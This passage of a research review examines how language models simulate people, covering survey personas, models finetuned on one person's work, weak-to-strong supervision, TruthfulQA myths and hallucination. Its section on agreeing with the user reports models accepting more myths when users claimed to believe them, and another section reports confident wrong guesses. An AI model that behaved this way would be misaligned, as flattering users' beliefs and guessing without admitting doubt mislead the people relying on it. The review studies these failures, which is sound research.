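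In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4's answers for broad groups were also inconsistent with its answers for the smaller groups within them. When GPT-4 answered as a man or a woman, with no other details, it mostly said that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When the description also gave race, education and religion, it mostly said that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In a real survey, the answers of all the smaller groups of women combine to give the answers of women as a whole.

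Always picking the most common answer would be enough to cause this inconsistency. Suppose a population has three equal groups. In two of them, 55% favour option A and 45% option B, and in the third everyone favours B. Overall, 63% favour B, so a model that picks the most common answer would give B for the whole population. For the separate groups it would give A, A and B, which implies that two-thirds of the population favour A. A model that stored a population and drew at random from the people who fit the description would not produce this conflict.

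Models can come close to the average human answer while giving answers that vary too little. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on a 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans said which instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions, and how many packs. The experiment was unpublished, so the models could hardly have memorised the results. Some models came fairly close to the average number of packs, but their answers bunched together. The best model's answers would have to change by an average of 1.5 packs each to match the human distribution. If the model had ignored the promotions and repeated the overall human distribution every time, the figure would have been 0.6.

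Promotions had little effect on the human participants, so predictions that ignored them lost little accuracy and were hard for the models to beat. The models did much better at choosing brands, and several beat all the simple alternatives. However, the prompts stated how strongly each respondent preferred each brand, so the models did not have to infer how tastes varied.

### Whether finetuning removes variety

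Most of the models in these studies are chatbots, and it may be a mistake to ask a finetuned assistant to play a member of the public. A base model has not been trained to settle on one character, and a life story in the prompt gives it the start of a document that a particular person might have written.

One row of the table from Ahn and colleagues supports this reply. It shows that GPT-3, a base model, made the only predictions in the table that varied as much as people's answers. Argyle and colleagues had given it short first-person backstories built from the characteristics of real survey respondents. Ahn and colleagues also cite a newer method, Anamnesis, whose narrative backstories bring the distribution of opinions closer to the human one than ordinary descriptions do.

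GPT-3 explained only 10.8% of the differences between people, but even a faithful simulation could score low. Suppose that a life story accounts for a third of the variation in answers and the rest is unpredictable. A perfect simulator would draw one answer at random from those that such a person might give. Its answers would correlate with the real ones at 0.33 and so explain only 11% of the variation. Poor forecasts of individuals are therefore weak evidence against the view that a base model writes as a type of person, although this example doesn't show that GPT-3 was such a simulator.

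The comparison with GPT-3 has other problems. It rests on four questions about political attitudes, and the backstories included the respondents' ideology and party, which strongly predict such attitudes. Even so, the average answer was more accurate. No one gave the same backstories and questions to a finetuned version of GPT-3, so the wide spread could be due to the questions or the format of the prompt.

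GPT-4.1 allows a more direct comparison, though with a different kind of finetuning. Peng and colleagues finetuned it on participants' answers to earlier surveys. In the Megastudy, this raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at predicting what was specific to each person, and its averages moved further from the human ones, with the correlation falling from 0.77 to 0.59. Finetuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it, but the restored variety may not match how individual people differ.

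This fits the finding in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF models put nearly all their probability on a single token. If raters reward one good answer, training does nothing to preserve the range of answers people would give. Written reasoning seems to narrow the range further. Moon and colleagues found that models matched the human pattern across promotions best when they answered immediately, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.72 when the models reasoned freely first, and to 0.69 when they followed a set structure. The researchers suggest that a written justification commits the model to one answer.

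The problem persists in newer models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines on their questionnaire, using a score that combines five kinds of similarity to the human data. The newest release scored clearly worse than an earlier one in five lines and clearly better in none. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of 47 text-generating models. However, the score can't be used to distinguish good simulations from people, because a second sample of 100 real employees scored worse than the best models.

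### Answers that belong to the same person

One of those five kinds of similarity, how answers to different questions relate to each other, bears directly on whether a model writes as one inferred person. For example, employees who say they feel energetic at work also tend to say they are enthusiastic about it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related among the real employees, did the same for the simulated ones, and correlated the two sets of results. If a model answered every question by a separate vote, without regard to who was answering, its answers to different questions would not be related in this way.

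The text-generating models wrote all 68 answers in a single reply, so each answer could depend on the ones before it. Half of these models scored at least 0.73, and the best scored 0.81. The 14 models that return probabilities scored between 0.15 and 0.66. They received most or all of the questions together, but seem to answer each one almost independently of the others. When the researchers split the questions for one of these models into three requests, 98% of its answers stayed the same.

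The employee's description cannot explain the higher scores, because a regression on the description alone scored 0.23. The text-generating models seem to have made each simulated employee's answers consistent with one another as they wrote them. GPT-6 Luna, which is available in both forms, scored 0.57 when it wrote out its answers and 0.34 when it returned probabilities. However, the prompts also differed, and the researchers could not check that both versions were the same network.

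The inferred-writer view predicts this, since earlier answers are clues to who is writing. But a model that had learned which opinions usually go together could produce the same pattern without representing a person. A simulated employee may also give consistent answers that differ from the real employee's.

### Simulated people who know too much

Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so they cannot show whether a model reproduces people's ignorance. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried questions with numerical answers. They described an experiment in the prompt, gave each simulated participant a title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson", and had the model fill in that person's answer.

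Most participants simulated by several recent models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave exactly correct answers to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium (660 degrees Celsius). Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. On numerical questions, larger models simulated people no better than smaller ones, and if anything worse. In three other classic experiments, including a variation on Milgram's study of obedience, the largest model reproduced the human findings.

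GPT-4 did something similar in a story about a five-year-old girl who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. She has overheard her father say that the moon is 238,900 miles away. She divides by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts the result into 166 days, and every figure is correct.

These models did not copy the mistakes that a particular participant would make, or imitate a random member of the public, whose guess about aluminium could easily be wrong by hundreds of degrees. Their simulated answers contained few errors, so a simulated crowd's right answer does not come from opposite errors cancelling out.

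Aher and colleagues suspect that finetuning for truthfulness causes the distortion, because earlier GPT models did not show it. Those models may also simply have known less. The training text is another possible cause. Few people write down a guess at the melting point of aluminium, and those who mention it have usually looked it up. Even a model that imitated such text perfectly would have seen little evidence of the public's ignorance, and a surname in the prompt does not indicate that this person would have to guess.

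### Combining repeated guesses

In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking a model a numerical question more than once improves its estimate. There would be little to gain from asking again if the model's single answer were already the average of many people's estimates. In one set of 15 questions, models estimated how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a measuring cup or a shot glass. The researchers had filled the containers by hand to find the true numbers.

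The comparison was between one answer at temperature 0 and the median (middle value) of 30 answers at temperature 1. Errors in the table are fractions of the true number, so an estimate of 150 marbles when there are 100 has an error of 0.5.

| Model | Error of one answer | Error of the median of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 29.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.82 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 6.55 | 0.49 |
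| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

A crowd of human participants had an error of 0.57 by the same method. For most of the models, a single answer was therefore far from the average of a sensible crowd, although the model could come close to it over many attempts.

The enormous errors in the middle column probably come from a few absurd answers, which a median ignores. Using the mean of the 30 answers instead of the median gave Llama 2 an error of 4,556. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from repetition, but its single answers can't have been good averages already, since a program that answered 0 to every question would also have an error of 1.

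It is less clear how the 30 answers relate to the people in the training data. The models reasoned step by step each time, so their answers could differ because they assumed a different marble size or made an arithmetic mistake. Chuang and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler, which found that averaging several guesses from the same person also improves accuracy, an effect known as "the crowd within". The gain from averaging a model's answers shows that one answer does not summarise everything the model might have said, but it does not show that each answer represents a different source.

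Memory cannot explain the gain either. Chuang and colleagues repeated the test with events that took place after the models' training data ended, and the median again did at least as well as the other methods. One question gave Ford's vehicle sales for the second quarter of 2023 and asked for sales in the same quarter of 2024. Other questions asked for Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state in the 2024 presidential election.

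On these questions, the median of five answers was more accurate than the most common answer among 30. A plurality vote suits questions with few possible answers. When a model can answer with any number, two reasonable estimates rarely match exactly, so the most common answer may have only a few votes.

As with votes among sources, repetition did not remove errors that most of the answers shared. The election forecasts were too favourable to the Democrats even after the researchers took the median. In a smaller test on the 2025 German election, the models forecast less accurately, and taking the median improved accuracy less consistently.

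Combining different models may help more if their errors differ. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) pooled the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with those of 925 people in a three-month tournament. Earlier work had found that individual models usually do worse than a human crowd, but the pooled forecasts rivalled the crowd's. If each model already carried the judgement of a large crowd, a single model should have been able to do this without pooling.

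## Models trained to imitate one person

The simulated respondents in those surveys got their identity from a few lines in a prompt. Researchers can give a model much more information about one person by finetuning it on that person's books, games or judgements. A model that copied the person faithfully would also repeat their mistakes.

### A language model of a philosopher

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, finetuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept the model's first four answers to each rather than picking the best. Then 425 people tried to find Dennett's answer among the five.

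Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, readers of philosophy blogs 48%, and ordinary participants about as often as chance. If the experts guessed blindly among the five answers whenever they didn't recognise Dennett's, a score of 51% means they recognised it about 39% of the time. The test is hard, though, because one convincing answer among the model's four is enough to mislead a participant.

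Some of the model's answers expressed views unlike Dennett's, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it did not reliably represent his opinions. They also point out that the experiment was not a Turing test, in which a judge can question the other party before deciding.

The resemblance is weak evidence of where the content of the answers came from. GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of text by other people before it was trained on Dennett's collected works, so an answer about free will could combine his tone with an argument that many philosophers have made. A better test would use questions on which Dennett disagreed with most of his colleagues, or facts that he got wrong in print.

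### Novelists' complete works

More recent experiments have used fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), writers with postgraduate training in creative writing and language models both imitated well-known authors, and readers compared the results. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study, found that expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models were only prompted, but that this preference reversed when researchers finetuned the models on an author's complete works.

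Finetuning removed the officious tone typical of ChatGPT. The model imitating Tony Tulathimutte became more ribald and profane, and the one imitating Junot Díaz used his kind of Spanish slang and some humour. Finetuning on a few books can therefore replace a chatbot's usual character with a much more specific one.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* calls this "style extraction", a narrower claim than saying the model has become a copy of the author. Readers judged the passages' quality and their faithfulness to an author's voice. They may prefer a passage that is better than what the author would have written, and a passage full of Díaz's slang can still get its ideas from other writers.

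### Models of individual chess players

Chess allows a stricter test because researchers can compare each prediction with the move the person made. They usually start with Maia, a set of nine networks that each predict the moves of people at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, reports that Maia predicted human moves less accurately when it searched through possible continuations, as strong chess programs do.

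McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, finetuned a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 players on the website Lichess. They tested each copy on games by the same player that were not in its training data, and left out each side's first five moves because people repeat their openings. On average, the finetuned copies predicted moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the Maia network closest to the player's level. The gain depended on how many games the player had played.

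| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal models predicted moves of every quality better, including serious blunders. Some of a player's mistakes must therefore be habits, which lowering the temperature may not remove. But both kinds of model predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, which suggests that many blunders are irregular. A low-temperature copy might therefore play better than the person, as the networks trained under a rating cap did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not test this, because they measured prediction rather than playing strength.

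They also used the models to identify players. They ran all 400 on 100 games by one player and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly, which was that player's own model 98.3% of the time. When they used only blunders, about 35% of the moves, this rose to 98.9%. The difference is about two players in 400, so it is weak evidence that mistakes are more distinctive than other moves, but they are clearly distinctive enough to identify a player. Openings helped a lot. Without the first 15 moves by each side, the method found the right player only 55% of the time, although it also had fewer moves to work with.

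A small advantage per move is enough for this because it adds up. Over 2,500 moves, a model that is right 55% of the time predicts about 1,375 correctly, and one that is right 50% of the time predicts about 1,250. Chance typically changes either total by only about 25.

Players share much of their behaviour with others, so even these personal models are mostly models of chess players in general, with adjustments. In the table, a network matched only to the player's approximate level already predicts more than half of the moves, and training on 40,000 personal games adds about five percentage points. With 1,000 games, the personal model did worse than the general one, probably because it overfitted the small sample. Personal models were also significantly less accurate when training started from random parameters instead of Maia's.

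A newer method uses this overlap by matching a new player to similar players whose games it already has, then finetuning from that starting point. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), 20 games by the new player were enough to raise accuracy by more than 1.9 percentage points.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that accuracy fails to capture the natural variability of human decisions. If someone opens half their games with the king's pawn and half with the queen's, a model that always predicts the king's pawn matches half of those moves. A model that picks between the two at random also matches half, but only this second model varies its openings as the person does.

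### Recognising a writer from one text

Language models also learn about individuals in pretraining, without special finetuning. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. Their best evidence comes from 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote which. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

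It also gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments posted after its training data ended. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for people who had not posted there.

A model might identify a paper's author from its subject alone. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers on language technology and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the problem each one addresses. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name the author, it succeeded 76% of the time. Subject matter explains much of the success but perhaps not all of it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of writing style, because a full paper also gives more detail about its subject and often cites the authors'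 earlier work.

Fable's explanations mix the two kinds of clue. Fable attributed a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability* to Caspar Kaiser because the reviewer called himself mainly a wellbeing researcher, held a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and used British spelling. Somebody with a good directory of researchers could have reasoned the same way. A model can have enough information about a person to recognise them without being able to predict what they would say about another topic.

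Desai and colleagues gave Opus only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in that account's style. They then asked Opus who had written the comments. It named the intended account from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. But the same model wrote and judged the comments, so it could have identified an account from a crude caricature.

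These results support one part of the inferred-writer view, since a text can contain enough clues for a model to narrow its guess to a single person. This seems possible only for people who write a lot in public. Fable named none of the conference reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, compared with 76% of those it rated as most familiar. For most people, a model can at best infer what kind of writer they are. Desai and colleagues asked the models to name the writer and explain their answers, so the experiment does not show that a model identifies the writer when it is simply answering a question.

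### Learning from one fallible labeller

In the chess experiments, a model did well if it made the same move as the person. But when a person's judgements serve as training labels, developers usually want the model to learn what the person was trying to judge, without the mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) tested whether this happens. It studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the person.

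They finetuned the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then finetuned a much larger base model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure is the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the student closes:

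$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, whereas a student that copied the supervisor perfectly would have recovered none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
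| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were similar in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

In nearly every setting, the student outperformed the only labeller it learned from. Each question had one label, so the student had to do better by generalising from other questions or by using what it already knew. There were no other labellers to average, and the proof that a model can beat one noisy source does not fully explain the result, because that proof relies on varied answers to the same question.

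On a sample of the language tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as finetuning them on correct answers, so they clearly knew a lot already. The labels may therefore have done little more than show what kind of answer was wanted, while the knowledge came from pretraining. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic, because the pretraining text probably contained similar questions answered by people.

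An image classification experiment partly answers this worry. An older classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled photographs to train a newer network, which had been pretrained on images without labels and so had not seen the right answers at that stage. The newer network reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap between the older classifier and the ceiling.

### Which mistakes the student copies

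The students did copy some errors. Burns and colleagues found that a student often agreed with its supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student gives the same answer to 80, they must share at least ten wrong answers. Some of these shared errors could come from questions that both models find hard. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it saw more of the supervisor's labels. That pattern is hard to explain without copying. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained on unlimited labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and perform no better.

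Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also reduced copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer when that answer disagrees with the label. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

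*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) states that a student model inherits the teacher's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose a teacher marking essays always adds three points to long ones and takes three off short ones. The teacher's mood also moves each mark up or down by four points at random. The marks' average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A model trained on enough of these marks learns the preference for length but cannot predict the moods, so its squared error is 9.

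A second teacher has no such preference, but their marks swing by six points with their mood, which gives a squared error of 36. This teacher is less accurate than the first, yet a model trained on their marks could end up with almost no error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* argues more generally that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from.

In the first teacher's case, the improvement of 16 equals the average squared disagreement between the model and the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result, that under certain assumptions a student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The assumptions matter because a student that disagreed at random would do worse than its supervisor.

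A small language model's errors can follow patterns too intricate for a student model trained on its answers to learn from limited data. Researchers disagree about what stops the student from learning them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops early. It then analyses a case in which the student and teacher have equal capacity and training runs to completion, so the explanation may differ from one setting to another.

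Other work is more sceptical about how much the method can achieve. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that, within its framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the truth, because both the labels and the model's earlier training are biased. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes a persistent performance gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones. Confident wrong labels are especially harmful when the new questions differ from those the supervisor trained on, so the paper proposes learning when to trust the supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that most theory assumes clean data, whereas real labels often contain systematic biases. Krestnikov's networks also had difficulty with a consistent false rule.

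Human labellers may be harder for a model to outperform than small models. Language models learn to predict what people say during pretraining, whereas Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not learned to predict what small models say. A person's mistakes may therefore be much easier for a model to imitate than the experiments suggest.

### A better answer or a better copy

A model can become more accurate while becoming less like the person it imitates. If a person gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, for example, a model can correct any of the 30 mistakes only by answering differently from that person.

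| Model | Same answer as the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 100 | 70 |
| Corrects 20 of the 30 mistakes | 80 | 90 |
| Always right | 70 | 100 |

In a few of the settings where the confidence term worked best, students, like the model in the middle row, were right more often than they agreed with their supervisor. By the standard McIlroy-Young and colleagues used for chess, these students would have been poor models of their supervisor.

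A model of a particular writer involves the same choice, though usually nobody makes it explicitly. If the Dennett model silently corrected a date that Dennett got wrong, it would be more truthful but less like him, and a reader who wanted his opinion couldn't tell which parts of an answer came from his books. Broad pretraining makes such corrections possible only where other sources disagree with the writer. When the writer repeats a mistake that most people make, his or her own text and the rest of the training data both make the model more likely to repeat it.

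## Common misconceptions and answers reached by reasoning

A vote among sources is least accurate on questions where most of them make the same mistake. To test models on such questions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis, a popular but false belief.

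Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in text like the model's training data. GPT-3 also made errors that didn't repeat a popular mistake. For example, it multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643.

A model can learn a falsehood from text even if the people who wrote it don't believe it. The largest GPT-3 model generated the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but many people who write that are only describing a superstition. Another of its answers was that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. If a model gives the most common answer, it gives the one that appears most often in text, which may not be the one most people believe.

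### Choosing and grading the questions

The researchers first wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong and tested them on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They dropped the questions that it consistently answered correctly over several samples, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them first. Because they were looking for weak points, a TruthfulQA score doesn't show how often a model gives false answers in ordinary use.

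An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. The standard is literal, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though an astrologer would accept it. A model that always answered "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
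|---|---|---|---|
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| GPT-3 with its best prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |

The person in the first row answered 250 of the questions, with a suggested two minutes for each. That person scored 94% but could look things up, and a random member of the public would probably do worse.

Nearly two-thirds of GPT-3's truthful answers were uninformative. Andreas cites the same 58% for GPT-3 when it answers as the careful "Professor Smith". Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. The better prompt therefore seems to have made GPT-3's answers more evasive rather than better informed, so the "Professor Smith" result is weaker evidence that prompting a model to imitate a better writer improves its answers.

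### Why larger models did worse

Larger models do better on most tests, but on TruthfulQA the largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J, an open model similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. Only the largest GPT-3 answered with the superstition that it brings bad luck.

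Imitation would explain this, because a larger model predicts its training text more accurately, including the false sentences. The researchers also generated the answers at temperature 0, which favours the most common answer.

The way the researchers chose the questions could have produced the same pattern. Suppose two models each answer half of the candidate questions correctly, independently of each other. If the researchers drop every question the larger model gets right, the larger model scores 0% on the remaining questions and the smaller one still scores 50%.

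Lin and colleagues made three checks. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3, although the researchers had not selected questions that it got wrong. Rewording the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not the problem. These results make imitation the likelier explanation. However, GPT-Neo/J was trained on text similar to GPT-3's, and the researchers accept that some questions may exploit a weakness in understanding that larger models would overcome.

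The finding is now dated, since it applies mainly to models trained only to predict text. Lin and colleagues expected finetuning to help more than increasing model size.

### Newer models and newer tests

In 2025 the researchers released a version of the test in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models come close to the human score on this version. But its results also show that a high score on it does not necessarily mean much.

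Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer, such as its length and how many negative words it contains. Without access to the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words. The researchers also cite a four-billion-parameter language model that reached 83% after finetuning on the answer choices alone. Both models learned these patterns from TruthfulQA's own answers, so a model that wasn't trained on the test benefits only if it already tends to choose such answers. Finetuning on TruthfulQA may have given Alpaca a tendency to answer "no", which would have this effect. The researchers removed 314 of the 790 pairs to create a version of the test on which the six features are almost useless.

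Models may also have seen TruthfulQA's questions in training, because the questions have been public since 2021. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the benchmark has leaked into training data.

A different set of questions partly avoids the second problem. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 statements were true, all of them myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In an earlier study of psychology students, the two rates of belief were 63% and 51%.

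The models had to answer "True" or "False" first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason before it replies, but GPT-4o and the Llama models don't. Models can therefore beat the typical student on these myths without writing out their reasoning first. However, a program that answered "False" to everything would also have rejected every myth, and Koopman and Zuccon included no true statements to check for this.

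The result could also be explained by the model repeating what most texts say. The myths come from a 2009 book that debunks them, and people who write about such myths may be more likely than others to reject them. If 60% of people believe a myth but 70% of the texts that discuss it call it false, a model that repeats the majority view in those texts will correctly reject it. Koopman and Zuccon mention this possibility but say they can't test it because most developers don't disclose their training data.

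*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found that models gave wrong answers to an average of 44.8% of 28 items on myths about autism, compared with 36.2% for human participants. The models did better than people on technical claims that scientists have widely debunked, such as that screen use causes autism, but worse on claims about feelings and everyday behaviour, such as that autistic people have no empathy. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism, so some of them could draw on experience that few people write down. Cunningham's account of specialization would predict this contrast, since a model benefits from experts only on subjects that the experts write about.

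None of these comparisons isolates the cause of the improvement since 2021. Finetuning is the best-supported explanation, because researchers have changed it while keeping the base model fixed. But part of the gain from finetuning may come from a tendency to contradict the question.

### Guesses where sources are silent

A model can give a false answer that hardly any source contains. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and told it to give a date only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

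Kalai and his co-authors show that a base model should make such errors even if everything in its training text is true. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthday is not in the text. The model has learned that sentences about birthdays usually contain a date, so it gives one for these people too, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Under the paper's assumptions, the model gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

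This applies only to facts that follow no pattern and to models whose probabilities match how often things occur in the text. A program could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know" whenever a question was missing from its database. Finetuning could make a model say "I don't know" more often, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of ten prominent tests it examined give no credit for that answer. On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from not answering.

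The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to charge

$$\text{penalty for a wrong answer}=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so "I don't know" is the better reply.

Users can't easily recognise a guess by its tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in only 25% of their wrong answers, compared with 11% of their right ones. Of the answers that expressed no doubt, 40% were wrong.

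### Agreeing with the user

The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to a false answer. Koopman and Zuccon repeated their test with "I truly believe" or "I'm very sceptical of" in front of each myth. In general, the models accepted the most myths when the user claimed to believe them and the fewest when the user claimed to be sceptical.

They then had a language model write one passage supporting each myth and one opposing it, and put one of the two in the prompt. The table shows the share of myths each model accepted.

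| Model | Myth alone | With the supporting passage | With the critical passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% | 0% |

A language model wrote these passages from what it had already learned, so they should have contained little new evidence. Three of the four models still changed many of their answers. The results also rule out the simplest version of the worry about the missing true statements, because these three models clearly did answer "True". Repeated persuasion may add to the effect. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's scores moved further from their baseline after three rounds of deceptive evidence than after one.

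Aggregation directly explains only errors that many sources share. A vote can't produce a birthday that no source gave, and its result shouldn't depend on what the user believes unless that belief changes the weights of the sources. On the inferred-writer view, stating a belief might make an agreeing answer more likely, because people who state a belief online often get replies from others who share it. RLHF would have the same effect if raters prefer replies that agree with them.

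Two simple checks should help tell these errors apart. The predictions in the table follow from the explanations above, assuming a temperature of 1.

| Source of the error | If the user asks again | If the user first states the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Many sources share it | Usually the same answer | Usually the same answer |
| Sources are silent | Often a different answer | Often a different answer |
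| The model agrees with the user | The same answer | The answer reverses |

Real errors can have more than one cause. A user who believes a popular myth gives a model both reasons to repeat it.

### Whether a model represents truth

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues that AI assistants gave more false answers when the prompt described a less educated user. A model whose answers depend on who is asking may have the correct answer available and not give it. This raises the question of whether a model represents the truth of a statement separately from what people say about it.

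Researchers can study a model's internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that state. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models plain statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each one. They averaged the lists for true and false statements separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and how far a new statement's internal state lies along it indicates whether the model treats the statement as true.

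In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. The two kinds of statements have little in common except that they can be true or false.

The direction also affected how the models labeled statements. Marks and Tegmark asked them to label translations as true or false, and shifted the internal state along the direction while the model read each one. On false translations, the shift moved the 70-billion-parameter model 81% of the way from how it normally labels false statements to how it labels true ones. On true translations, the opposite shift moved it 95% of the way toward how it labels false ones.

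The researchers also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. Likelier negated statements of this kind tend to be false, and probes that had learned to recognise likely text often did worse than chance on them. However, shifting the models' internal state along the direction for likely text also changed many of their labels, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

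Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial facts, so almost everything true in their data is also commonly believed. Even if the probe classified these statements perfectly, it could be detecting common belief, or what reliable sources write, rather than truth. This is a serious objection, and Marks and Tegmark accept it.

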